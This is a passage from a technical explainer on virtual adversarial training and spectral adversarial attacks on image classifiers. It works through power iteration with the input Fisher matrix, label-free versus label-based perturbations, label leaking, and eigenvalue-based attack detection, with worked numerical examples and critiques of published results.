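Two misprints in the papers could mislead someone implementing the method. The update formula in the 2015 paper takes the gradient at εd instead of ξd, which the paper's pseudocode correctly uses. The pseudocode in the 2017 paper omits the final multiplication by ε, which the formula in its text includes.

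### From a tiny step to a large radius

Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in all their 2017 experiments. The code released with the paper, *vat tf*, uses perturbation radii of 8 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 to 3.5 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The algorithm thus measures curvature over a distance of 10⁻⁶, then moves up to ten million times further in the direction it finds, to a point where the quadratic approximation may no longer hold.

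If the three-class model's logits are linear in the inputs, the quadratic approximation is accurate at a small radius but less so at a larger one. At a radius of 0.1 it gives a divergence of 0.0076, and the exact values for the two signs of the eigenvector are 0.0075 and 0.0077. At a radius of 1 it gives 0.763, but the exact values are 0.572 and 0.716. The true maximum at that radius is 0.729, in the direction (−0.64, 0.77). The eigenvector with the better sign still reaches 98% of this maximum, but ½ε²λ₁ is a poor estimate of the smoothness loss. VAT avoids this estimation error by computing the actual KL divergence at x + r.

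The approximation can be much less accurate for a deep network. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, the logits are linear only within a small region around the input, and a long step crosses into regions with different gradients. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues found that the radius with the best validation accuracy produced almost unrecognisable images. At such a radius, the algorithm returns a direction that is known to be the worst only for small steps, and the resulting smoothness loss is a lower bound on the true maximum.

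### What it costs

Each of the K iterations needs one backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the input. VAT then needs one more for the gradient of the smoothness loss with respect to the network's weights, and another for the ordinary loss, so each training step takes K + 2 backpropagations. With K = 1, that is three, compared with one in ordinary training. Miyato and colleagues accordingly estimate that VAT requires no more than three times the computation of training without it.

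This count assumes that training treats r as a constant. In fact, r depends on the weights, because changing the weights changes the worst direction. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues tried to include this dependence and found that the derivative of r fluctuated too much to be useful. Ignoring the dependence gave better accuracy on new data and a smoother model. Accuracy improved again when they also held the original output p(y|x) fixed, so that the gradient was computed only through the output at the perturbed input.

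### Exact products

A finite difference only approximates Hd, but there are also exact ways to compute it. One follows the formula for H and multiplies d by J, then by diag(p) − ppᵀ, then by Jᵀ. For d = (1, 0) in the example, the three steps give (2, 0, 0), then (0.5, −0.3, −0.2), then (1, −0.6). Automatic differentiation can carry out the first and last steps without building J. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues cited a general method for computing the exact product, published by Pearlmutter in 1994, but decided against it because it was awkward to implement in some software of the time.

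The 2018 paper by Zhao and colleagues uses the definition of G instead. For a current direction η,

$$G\eta = \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[(g_y^{\mathsf T}\eta)\, g_y\big] = \sum_y p_y\,(g_y^{\mathsf T}\eta)\, g_y .$$

The computer takes the inner product of η with each class's gradient, multiplies that gradient by the result, and takes a weighted average over the classes. In the example, the inner products of (1, 0) with the three gradients are −1, 1 and 1, and the weighted average is again (1, −0.6). Once η has converged, averaging the squared inner products also gives the top eigenvalue.

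The sum needs a gradient for every class, which is manageable with ten classes but much harder with the 1,000 in ImageNet's standard classification task. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample labels at random from the output distribution, about a fifth as many as there are classes, and average over those. They also tried the Lanczos algorithm, which uses the same products but can find several eigenvectors at once. Their timings, in seconds, were:

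| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos, all classes | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Lanczos, sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.23 |
| Power iteration, all classes | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Power iteration, sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

Sampling makes power iteration about 15 times faster on ImageNet but hardly faster on CIFAR-10. In their other experiments, Zhao and colleagues used sampling only for ImageNet, and they report that the perturbations were no less effective. The estimate probably gets worse for very confident predictions, where almost every draw returns the same class. The comparison doesn't include finite differences, which need one backpropagation per iteration regardless of the number of classes. The exact sum is more attractive when there are few classes and many iterations, because the gradients g_y stay the same across iterations.

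### Why one iteration is often enough

In practice, VAT nearly always uses a single iteration. This can seem too few, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, for their radio signals with 256 input values, at most about 1.2% of random directions have an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more with the most sensitive direction.

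The rank of H, which is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, explains much of what the first multiplication achieves. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ maps the vector of all ones to zero. With C classes, its rank is therefore C − 1, and the rank of H is at most C − 1. On CIFAR-10, H has 3,072 eigenvalues, at most nine of which are non-zero. Moving the input along any of the other 3,063 eigenvectors leaves the output unchanged to second order.

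A random d has almost all its length in those useless directions. Multiplying by H once removes that part and leaves a vector in a space of at most nine dimensions. Further iterations can only improve the direction within that space. The next table gives the share of the maximum divergence reached under the quadratic approximation, for three hypothetical sets of nine eigenvalues and a starting vector with equal components along all 3,072 eigenvectors.

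| Iterations K | One eigenvalue of 1, eight of 0 | One of 1, eight of 0.5 | Nine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.29% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The first iteration multiplies the divergence by about 3,000 when only one eigenvalue is non-zero, and by about 410 and 340 in the other two cases. Later iterations help only in the middle case, where the other eigenvalues are large enough to affect the direction found by the first iteration but small enough that the choice of direction still matters. If all nine are equal, every direction in the nine-dimensional space is equally damaging, so later iterations can't improve the perturbation. An unlucky starting direction can do worse than the table suggests, as (0.707, 0.707) did in the two-input example.

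The rank argument is weaker for ImageNet, where up to 999 eigenvalues can be non-zero. But a classifier often gives nearly all its probability to a few classes. The entries of diag(p) − ppᵀ for the remaining classes are then close to zero, so those classes add little to H unless their logits have very large gradients.

Experiments agree that the first iteration matters most. Miyato and colleagues trained networks with different values of K, on MNIST with all the labels and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The measured smoothness of the trained networks changed greatly between K = 0 and K = 1 and then levelled off. On CIFAR-10 the test error, with its standard deviation over repeated runs, was:

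| K | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.18% (± 0.38) |
| 2 | 14.19% (± 0.16) |
| 4 | 14.25% (± 0.18) |

The differences are well within the variation between runs. Miyato and colleagues infer that λ₁ must be much larger than λ₂ in these networks. That would explain the result, but so would nine equal eigenvalues, which would also make extra iterations pointless. They caution that K = 1 might not suffice for other datasets or models, whose eigenvalues may be less favourable. In 2015, they used five iterations when measuring smoothness rather than training for it.

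More iterations can make training worse. In the radio experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave the classifier one labelled example per class at each noise level. Accuracy was 43.84% with one iteration, 41.71% with two and 40.82% with five, and computing time rose by 19% and 38%. They suggest that the stronger perturbations pushed signals across the boundary between classes, so that the network learned to treat different kinds of signal as alike. Increasing the radius ε from 0.3 to 0.5 with one iteration also reduced accuracy, to 40.95%, which fits this explanation. But they varied one setting at a time, so the results don't show whether two iterations with a smaller radius would have done as well as one.

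### Choosing the probe length

The finite difference requires a small ξ, but computers store numbers with limited precision. For a CIFAR-10 image, the coordinates of a random direction of length 1 are typically about 0.018 in size, and multiplying by ξ = 10⁻⁶ reduces them to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If the pixels are unwhitened and lie in that range, adding the probe leaves about 90% of them unchanged. The resulting change in the output probabilities can also be smaller than the rounding error.

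Even so, 10⁻⁶ remains a common choice. It is the default in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and the 2026 radio experiments also used it. The form of the gradient may help explain why it works. Multiplying any difference between the two output distributions by Jᵀ produces a combination of the logit gradients. Rounding errors may make this the wrong combination, but the direction still lies in the small space where the output can change, so it is far better than a random one.

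If the difference rounds to zero, the gradient is also zero and the perturbation has no length. This is most likely when the model is very confident, because its probabilities hardly respond to a small step. The documentation for Shadow, a software library for training on unlabelled data, describes this problem, and the library can warn the user when a perturbation is shorter than a tenth of ε. Its default for ξ is 1.0, which is a million times the value in the 2017 paper and equal to its default for ε. With a probe that long, the algorithm takes the gradient of the KL divergence at a random point on the edge of the allowed region, much as multi-step attacks on that divergence do, and no longer approximates power iteration at the clean input.

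Rescaling g also needs care. Programs usually add a small constant to the length to avoid dividing by zero, but with ξ = 10⁻⁶ the gradient's length may be far smaller than this constant. Mohammadi's adaptation of the 2017 code, in *Add virtual adversarial training loss*, avoids this problem. It first divides the gradient by its largest entry, which brings it to an ordinary size, and then divides by its length, with 10⁻⁶ added under the square root.

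### Networks that change between passes

The algorithm assumes that the divergence is zero when the perturbation is zero. This holds only if the network computes the same function in both passes, which some common training techniques prevent. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units during training and normally makes a new selection for each pass, so two passes on the same image give different outputs.

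Suppose a new dropout selection alone changes the probabilities in the three-class example from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.51, 0.31, 0.18) and leaves the logit gradients unchanged. The gradient at r = 0 is then (0.02, 0.02) instead of zero. With d = (1, 0) and ξ = 10⁻⁶, the probe contributes only (0.000001, −0.0000006), which is more than 20,000 times shorter. The algorithm returns (0.707, 0.707), which is almost perpendicular to the true worst direction. More iterations don't correct the error, because dropout makes a new selection each time.

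The published experiments may have had this problem. Miyato and colleagues' networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN contained dropout layers that randomly switched off half the units, and in semi-supervised training on MNIST they added random noise to the hidden units. Mohammadi's adaptation of their code runs the perturbed pass in the same mode as the unperturbed one and does not keep the same units switched off. If the published experiments also switched off a new random set of units in each pass, this could be another reason why raising K from 1 to 4 made no difference on CIFAR-10. Switching off the same units in both passes avoids the problem, as does turning dropout off while computing r.

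Batch normalisation causes a similar problem. During training it rescales the values inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch, and at test time it uses running averages collected during training. If one pass uses the batch's statistics and the other uses the running averages, the outputs differ even without a perturbation, just as with dropout. If both use the batch's statistics, the divergence is zero without a perturbation, as it should be, but each image's output now depends on the perturbations of the other images in the batch. The extra passes can also feed perturbed images into the running averages, which then no longer match the statistics of ordinary inputs. Some implementations therefore stop updating these averages while they compute the perturbation.

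## How does a label-free perturbation differ from a label-based one?

A label-based perturbation raises the loss on one label, while a label-free perturbation changes the whole output distribution, weighting each label by the model's probability for it. On many inputs the two lie along nearly the same line, but the label-free one can point in the opposite direction, which makes the correct answer more likely.

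### Comparing the directions

For a label y, FGM follows the gradient g_y = Jᵀ(p − e_y), where J holds the gradients of the logits and e_y is the one-hot vector for y. Someone without a label might try averaging these gradients over the model's own probabilities, but the average is always zero:

$$\sum_y p_y\, g_y = J^{\mathsf T}(p - p) = 0 .$$

The gradients for different labels pull against one another and cancel exactly, which is why the KL divergence has no gradient at the clean input. The input Fisher matrix H averages the outer products g_y g_yᵀ instead. Since g_y and −g_y have the same outer product, nothing cancels, but the matrix keeps no record of which way each gradient pointed. For a direction d of length 1,

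$$d^{\mathsf T} H d = \sum_y p_y\,(g_y^{\mathsf T} d)^2 .$$

The label-free direction u makes this sum as large as possible, whereas FGM maximises the single term g_yᵀd.

With two classes, the label determines only the sign of the perturbation. Let w be the gradient of the first logit minus the gradient of the second, and let p be the probability of the first class. Then g₁ = −(1 − p)w, g₂ = pw and H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so g₁, g₂ and the dominant eigenvector of H all lie along w, with g₁ and g₂ pointing in opposite directions.

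With more than two classes, the label-free and label-based perturbations can lie along different lines. In the three-class example used for power iteration, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the label-free direction u is about (0.752, −0.659).

| Label | Gradient of its loss | Cosine between its line and u's | Share of the top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0.6) | 0.98 | 43% |
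| 2 | (1, −1.4) | 0.97 | 55% |
| 3 | (1, 0.6) | 0.31 | 2% |

Classes 1 and 2 account for nearly all of the eigenvalue, and u lies almost along their lines. Lowering the probability of class 3 means raising both of the other logits, a direction 72 degrees from u. If class 3 is the correct answer, the label-free perturbation mostly moves probability from one wrong class to another.

The label-free direction can also exist where the label-based one doesn't. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for fox, and the gradients of the three logits are 0, w and −w, respectively. For the label "cat", the loss gradient is 0.05w − 0.05w = 0, so FGM gives no direction. H is 0.1wwᵀ, so its top eigenvector lies along w, and a step either way along it makes "cat" less likely.

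### Which way along the line?

The quadratic approximation gives u and −u the same KL divergence, but at radius 1 their effects on the three-class model are very different. Moving along +u raises the probability of class 1 from 0.5 to 0.89. Moving along −u, which causes the larger KL divergence, raises the probability of class 2 from 0.3 to 0.78 and changes the prediction. The next table gives the cross-entropy loss for each possible correct label, assuming the logits are linear.

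| Correct label | Loss before | After FGM | After +u | After −u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.53 | 0.12 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 2.95 | 2.54 | 1.97 |

If class 1 is correct, −u does as much damage as FGM, but +u makes the model more confident in the right answer. If class 2 is correct, the model's original prediction is wrong, and −u corrects it. The direction with the larger divergence, −u, is therefore harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

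Power iteration can give either u or −u, depending on the random start, because multiplying by H never turns a vector by more than a right angle. A program could compute the divergence in both directions and keep the direction with the larger value, which takes two forward passes and no label. That would give a better estimate of the smoothness loss, but it would still choose −u when class 2 is correct.

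The perturbation's sign matters less in VAT than in an attack, because VAT trains the output at the perturbed input to match the output at the clean one, whichever way the perturbation points. Miyato and colleagues compared training with the two kinds of perturbation on MNIST, using the same network and all 60,000 labels. The test error was 1.11% with neither, 0.79% with label-based perturbations under the L∞ norm, 0.71% with label-based perturbations under the L2 norm, and 0.64% with VAT. The gap between the last two figures is small given their standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05, but choosing the perturbation without labels evidently did not increase the error.

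An attacker does need to choose the right sign for the perturbation. The one-step spectral attack (OSSA), which Zhao and colleagues built on the input Fisher matrix, uses a label to choose it. OSSA finds the top eigenvector without the label, then checks the loss on the label at the perturbed input and reverses the perturbation if the loss has not risen. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) instead choose the sign that lowers the probability of the original class more. This rule needs no label if the original class is the one the model predicted.

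### Spectral attacks compared with FGM

Zhao and colleagues searched along each attack's direction for the shortest perturbation that would fool a network. They used a different network for each dataset, the largest of which consisted of ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Mean shortest L2 norm, FGM | Mean shortest L2 norm, OSSA | Images fooled, FGM | Images fooled, OSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
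| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

On average, OSSA needed a perturbation 15% shorter on MNIST, 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 2% shorter on ImageNet. The paper doesn't report how much the lengths varied, so the ImageNet difference may be noise.

FGM follows the steepest increase in the loss, while OSSA uses the loss only to choose a sign. OSSA can still outperform FGM because the direction that raises the loss fastest isn't necessarily the shortest path to a different prediction. In the three-class model, the prediction changes when the logit of class 2 overtakes that of class 1. The shortest path to that point has length 0.1806 and raises one logit and lowers the other equally. Moving along −u takes 0.1810, while FGM with label 1 takes 0.1862 because it also shifts probability to class 3, even though it raises the loss faster at radii below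 about 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether OSSA perturbations transfer between networks on MNIST, at radius 2. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks fooled networks trained on FGM examples 22.5% of the time on average, compared with 80.5% in the other direction. They had no firm explanation for the difference. The two groups of networks also had different activation functions, so training may not be the only cause.

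A single straight step ignores how the worst direction changes along the way. Tron and colleagues therefore take one step along the top eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, recompute the matrix at the new point, and take another step. On a toy problem with two inputs, where the first step used 60% of the radius, this raised the share of changed predictions by about half a percentage point over the whole input square, and by almost one point near the centre, where the worst direction turns fastest. On MNIST, the second step helped most at medium radii, because there was little curvature to correct at small radii and neither approximation was reliable at large ones.

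Their experiments compare two steps only with one step. Once the input has moved from its original position, the KL divergence has an ordinary gradient, so an attacker can also use PGD to increase it. The training method TRADES uses this as its inner attack, with ten steps according to *SORA* (2026).

### Attacking the predicted label

A simpler way to do without labels is to use the model's most probable class as a pseudo-label and run FGM, FGSM or PGD against it. If the model's prediction is correct, this is identical to the attack with the correct label. Otherwise, the attack moves the input away from the wrongly predicted class and may correct the prediction. In the three-class example with class 2 correct, FGM against the predicted class 1 raises the probability of class 2 to 0.74.

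This method has a gradient at the clean input and a definite sign. In the example, it reaches a divergence of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.73. It works less well when two classes are nearly tied, because a tiny difference then determines which one becomes the pseudo-label. It fails on the cat photograph above, where the predicted label's gradient is zero.

As the top probability approaches 1, the KL divergence approaches the cross-entropy on the predicted label, so the two objectives become almost the same for very confident predictions. The computations still differ. For example, if a two-class model is 99.9999% confident and w has length 1, the gradient of the loss on the predicted label has length 10⁻⁶. With a probe of length 10⁻⁶, VAT computes a gradient of length at most 10⁻¹², which rounding is far more likely to spoil. The loss on the other class has a gradient of length almost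 1.

An attacker can use that last gradient by aiming for an unlikely class. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested an attack that lowers the loss on the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so that class is almost certainly wrong, and the attack doesn't need the correct label. They attacked Inception v3 with L∞ radii measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

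An attack doesn't need the correct label to be strong. One step towards the least likely class reduced the network's accuracy from 78.4% to between 27% and 31% at radii from 2 to 16. FGSM with the correct label reduced it to between 31% and 37%, over a slightly wider range of radii. The gap was much larger with many small steps. At radius 16, the iterated least-likely-class attack reduced accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 25.9% for the iterated attack that used the correct label.

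### Label leaking

Using the correct label can even make an attack misleadingly weak. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples and tested it on new ones, it classified the altered images much more accurately than the unaltered ones. They called this effect label leaking. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same image perturbed without it.

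Their explanation is that a one-step attack changes images in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, and the network learns to recognise the change. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient, which in the three-class model are (−, +) for label 1, (+, −) for label 2 and (+, +) for label 3. Each label therefore produces a different perturbation, and a network that can detect which one was added can infer the label. A perturbation computed only from the model's outputs carries no such information about the true label, since it would be the same whichever label was correct.

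Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used attacks without the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their results are more varied and harder to recognise. Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST network from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues, and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leak because it was too small to hide the damage from the attack.

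Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label. They recommend using the predicted label instead, or maximising the cross-entropy between the model's full output distributions before and after the perturbation, as in VAT.

### Combining the label with the output distribution

Some recent attacks use both. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, object that label-based attacks often produce "pseudo-attacks", perturbations that raise the loss without changing the predicted class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of how cross-entropy can cause this. With ten classes, of which the first is correct, compare two possible outputs:

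- Output A gives the first class 0.11, the second 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, with a loss of 2.21.
- Output B gives the first class 0.49, the second 0.51 and the others nothing. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the error. Wei and colleagues hope to prevent this by adding the KL divergence to the objective, but the divergence can also be larger for A than for B. If the model originally gave the first two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 2.15 for A and 0.66 for B.

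Their first method, single point perturbation (SPP), takes repeated signed steps to maximise the sum of the cross-entropy on the correct label and the KL divergence from the original output. The gradient of this sum at a perturbed input x′ is

$$J(x')^{\mathsf T}\big(2\,p(x') - h - p(x)\big),$$

where h is the one-hot label. It is twice the gradient of a single cross-entropy whose target is the average of h and p(x). SPP is thus a label-based attack with a softened label. For label 1 in the three-class example, the target is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10).

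The other method, structured confidence perturbation (SCP), finds the top eigenvector of the input Fisher matrix and takes one step of size ε along the signs of its entries. To avoid building the full matrix, it finds the top eigenvector of a much smaller one, with one row and column per class, and converts the result. The published algorithm doesn't check the eigenvector's sign, so some perturbations may make the correct answer more likely. The step is guaranteed to maximize the quadratic divergence under the L∞ norm only when H has a single non-zero eigenvalue.

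Wei and colleagues judge these attacks mainly by the networks trained on them. The results below are for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, at an L2 radius of 0.5.

| Training method | What its attack maximises | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Median top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 78.87% | 62.37% | 0.144 |
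| TRADES | KL divergence | 80.72% | 64.93% | 0.301 |
| SPP | Both | 81.90% | 70.15% | 0.113 |
| SCP | Quadratic approximation to KL | 82.69% | 70.47% | 0.029 |

Wei and colleagues use the first three rows to argue that the combined objective is better than either part. However, the rows differ in more than the attack, because TRADES also trains the network with a different loss. Another experiment also counts against their argument. Accuracy changed only mildly when they varied the weight on the KL term in SPP from 0.1 to 2, so the gain of nearly eight points over PGD probably comes largely from something other than that term.

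SCP's lead also disappeared on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With ResNet-18, its robust accuracy was 23.20%, compared with 24.30% for SPP. Wei and colleagues suggest that having many classes makes the estimate of the Fisher matrix noisier. But their algorithm sums over every class instead of sampling, so sampling noise cannot be the reason. It is more plausible, as they also suggest, that SPP benefits from taking several steps and that the networks had not fitted this dataset well.

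### What the top eigenvalue measures

Label-free methods also produce the top eigenvalue λ₁ of H, which several researchers use to measure how vulnerable a model is. Zhao and colleagues found the smallest perturbation that would fool the network on each of 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The size of this perturbation fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of λ₁ rose.

A two-class model with linear logits shows where such a line could come from. Let a be the gap between the two logits. The shortest step to the decision boundary has length a/‖w‖. For a confident prediction, p(1 − p) is close to e⁻ᵃ, so λ₁ is close to e⁻ᵃ‖w‖². Solving for a gives

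$$\text{shortest step} \approx \frac{2\ln\|w\| - \ln\lambda_1}{\|w\|} .$$

If ‖w‖ is similar across images, this is a straight line in ln λ₁. Within one network, the eigenvalue may therefore mostly reflect prediction confidence, which anyone can read from the output probabilities.

Comparisons between networks are less reliable. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose averaging λ₁, or its reciprocal, over a dataset to compare models without running attacks. They report that this average correlates strongly with vulnerability to attacks, and interpret a small eigenvalue at a confident prediction as a sign of a stable region.

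Logistic regression is a counterexample, because λ₁, like the smoothness loss, can fall as the weights grow. For an input at distance 1 from the decision boundary, a model with a weight vector of length 10 looks more than 90 times as robust as one with length 2, although a step just over 1 changes both models' predictions. The problem is worse for the average reciprocal. If 99 inputs have an eigenvalue of 1 and one very confident input has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶, the average is about 10,000.

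The results of Wei and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training with TRADES gave about twice the median eigenvalue of training with PGD, but higher robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also use upper bounds on λ₁ to rank architectures, with DenseNet-121 as the least robust and the transformer ViT-B/16 as the most. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, however, ViT-B/16 did markedly worse than the convolutional networks under every training method they tried. CIFAR-10 is a small dataset, and transformers do poorly when trained on small datasets, so this result tests the ranking only under those conditions.

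The bound itself needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues state that λ₁ is at most the largest p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared spectral norm of J, the most that J can stretch a vector. In the three-class example this limit is 0.25 × 4 = 1, but λ₁ is 1.525. The correct bound is twice as large:

$$\lambda_1 \le 2\,\max_k\, p_k(1-p_k)\,\|J\|_2^2 .$$

The paper's own table of network components includes the factor of two for the softmax function. Under the corrected bound, λ₁ must still be small when the output is very confident, unless the logits are very steep.

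### Detecting attacks

Zhao and colleagues also used the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples. An attack usually moves an image towards a decision boundary, where the output is less certain and λ₁ is larger. They computed the top 20 eigenvalues for ordinary, noisy and adversarial images and trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to identify the adversarial images. With ten classes, at most nine of the 20 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

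They scored the detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one. They compared it with a detector that combines two older measures, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, older measures | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, older measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 96.11% | 82.43% | 80.18% | 76.40% |
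| One-step attack on a random wrong class | 98.47% | 95.78% | 93.68% | 94.45% |
| Optimisation-based attack | 95.67% | 95.35% | 99.45% | 93.77% |
| Iterated FGM | 99.10% | 98.81% | 99.43% | 98.90% |
| OSSA | 93.13% | 85.97% | 98.01% | 93.54% |

The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Detectors trained on one attack also detected other attacks, with AUCs between about 89% and 99% on MNIST.

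None of these tests includes an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the detector and tries to evade it. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Carlini and Wagner showing that a modified objective can bypass other detectors. An adaptive attacker could exploit the fact that the eigenvalue falls again beyond the boundary, as the model becomes confident in the wrong answer. In logistic regression with weights of length 2, an input at distance 1 from the boundary has an eigenvalue of 0.42. A step of 1 towards the boundary raises the eigenvalue to 1, but a step of 2 reaches the same distance on the other side, where it is 0.42 again. An attacker whose radius allows the longer step could therefore fool the model and leave the eigenvalue unchanged.

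### Why counting errors still takes labels

A tester can choose a perturbation without labels but still needs them to score the result. Without labels, the tester can count how many predictions changed, but some of those changes may have corrected a mistake. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a label-free attack changes 30 predictions. If all 30 were correct before, 50 images remain correct. If the attack changed all 20 of the wrong predictions and only 10 of the right ones, 70 remain correct. Robust accuracy, measured as the share of images that remain correct, could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

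## Why would smoothness around unlabelled inputs help a classifier learn?

Unlabelled inputs show which inputs are common and which are rare, even though they can't show whether a prediction is right. If each class forms its own clusters, the best decision boundary runs through the sparse regions between them. VAT moves the boundary towards those regions by penalising changes in the model's prediction near each training input.

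### The training objective

VAT minimises the sum of a labelled loss and a smoothness term:

$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} -\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{\text{all inputs}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r_{\text{vadv}};\theta)\big)$$

Here N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs, θ stands for the network's weights, and θ̂ is a copy of their current values that stays fixed during the step. In practice each step uses two random batches. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Miyato and colleagues used 32 labelled images for the first term and 128 images for the second.

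For a single input, the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the weights is

$$\sum_k \big(p_k(x+r)-p_k(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta z_k(x+r).$$

A training step therefore moves the output at the perturbed input towards the output at the clean input, not the reverse. *Revisiting consistency for semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) calls this one-way consistency. The program recomputes the clean output at the next step, so the target improves as the model does.

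VAT also treats r as a constant. This would not change the gradient if r were the exact maximiser because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient with the maximiser held fixed. Power iteration finds r only approximately, so the omitted term is not exactly zero, but it is too noisy to be useful.

### From clusters to boundaries

The argument for VAT starts from the cluster assumption. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) states that the inputs form separate clusters and that inputs in the same cluster belong to the same class. A boundary that cuts through a cluster must then misclassify part of it, so the best boundary lies in the gaps between clusters. This consequence is often called the low-density assumption.

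When the boundary passes within the perturbation radius of an input, a small perturbation can move that input across it, so the smoothness loss there is high. The average loss is therefore highest when the boundary runs through a dense region of inputs and lowest when it runs through a gap. Training to reduce this loss favours boundaries that run through gaps.

An example in which each input is a single number shows the effect. Class A has inputs at −3, −2.5, −2, −1.5 and −1, and class B has inputs at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. Only the inputs at −3 and 1 have labels. The model is a logistic regression with slope 4, and the radius is 0.5.

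| Loss | Boundary at −1 | Boundary at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled loss | 0.0003 | 0.0091 |
| Average smoothness loss | 0.085 | 0.017 |
| Total with α = 1 | 0.085 | 0.026 |
| Average smoothness loss with the gap filled in | 0.097 | 0.097 |

The labelled loss is lowest with the boundary at −1, midway between the two labelled inputs but on the edge of class A. Adding the smoothness loss makes 0 the better position. In the last row, three more inputs at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 fill the gap, and the smoothness loss no longer distinguishes between the two boundaries.

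The model's slope could also change. Raising the slope to 20 cuts the average smoothness loss to 0.00001 if the boundary is at 0, but increases the loss to 0.50 if the boundary is at −1. A model can therefore be both confident and smooth at every training input, as long as its boundary lies in a gap.

In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) prove for logistic regression that a sufficiently small virtual adversarial perturbation always moves the input towards the decision boundary. Training on the perturbed input pushes the boundary away from the original input. Inputs on the two sides push the boundary in opposite directions, so it tends to move towards the side with fewer inputs nearby. To choose the perturbation's sign, Kim and colleagues compute the divergence in both directions and keep the direction where it is larger.

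### The demonstration in two dimensions

Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. At first the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the smoothness loss was high along the boundary between labels. After 10 updates the boundary still ran across the data. Further training moved it away from the points, and the network then gave points in the same cluster the same label.

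The labelled loss fixes the predictions at a few points, and the smoothness loss extends those predictions to the inputs around them. Nearby unlabelled points then have the same prediction, which becomes the target for perturbations around them. Miyato and colleagues compare this to label propagation, an older algorithm that passes labels from each point to its neighbours. The mechanism works in the demonstration, where clusters and classes match, but this does not show that photographs have the same structure.

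### Why the worst direction may beat a random one

Random perturbation training (RPT) also penalises changes near each input, but in a random direction. Under the quadratic approximation, with n input values and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the input Fisher matrix H, the two penalties are

$$\text{VAT: } \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1, \qquad \text{RPT: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n}\sum_i \lambda_i .$$

An MNIST image has 784 input values. If H has only one non-zero eigenvalue, RPT's penalty is 1/784 of VAT's at the same radius, and RPT needs a radius 28 times as large to match it. Miyato and colleagues accordingly searched larger radii for RPT (1 to 50) than for VAT (0.05 to 5) in their supervised MNIST experiments.

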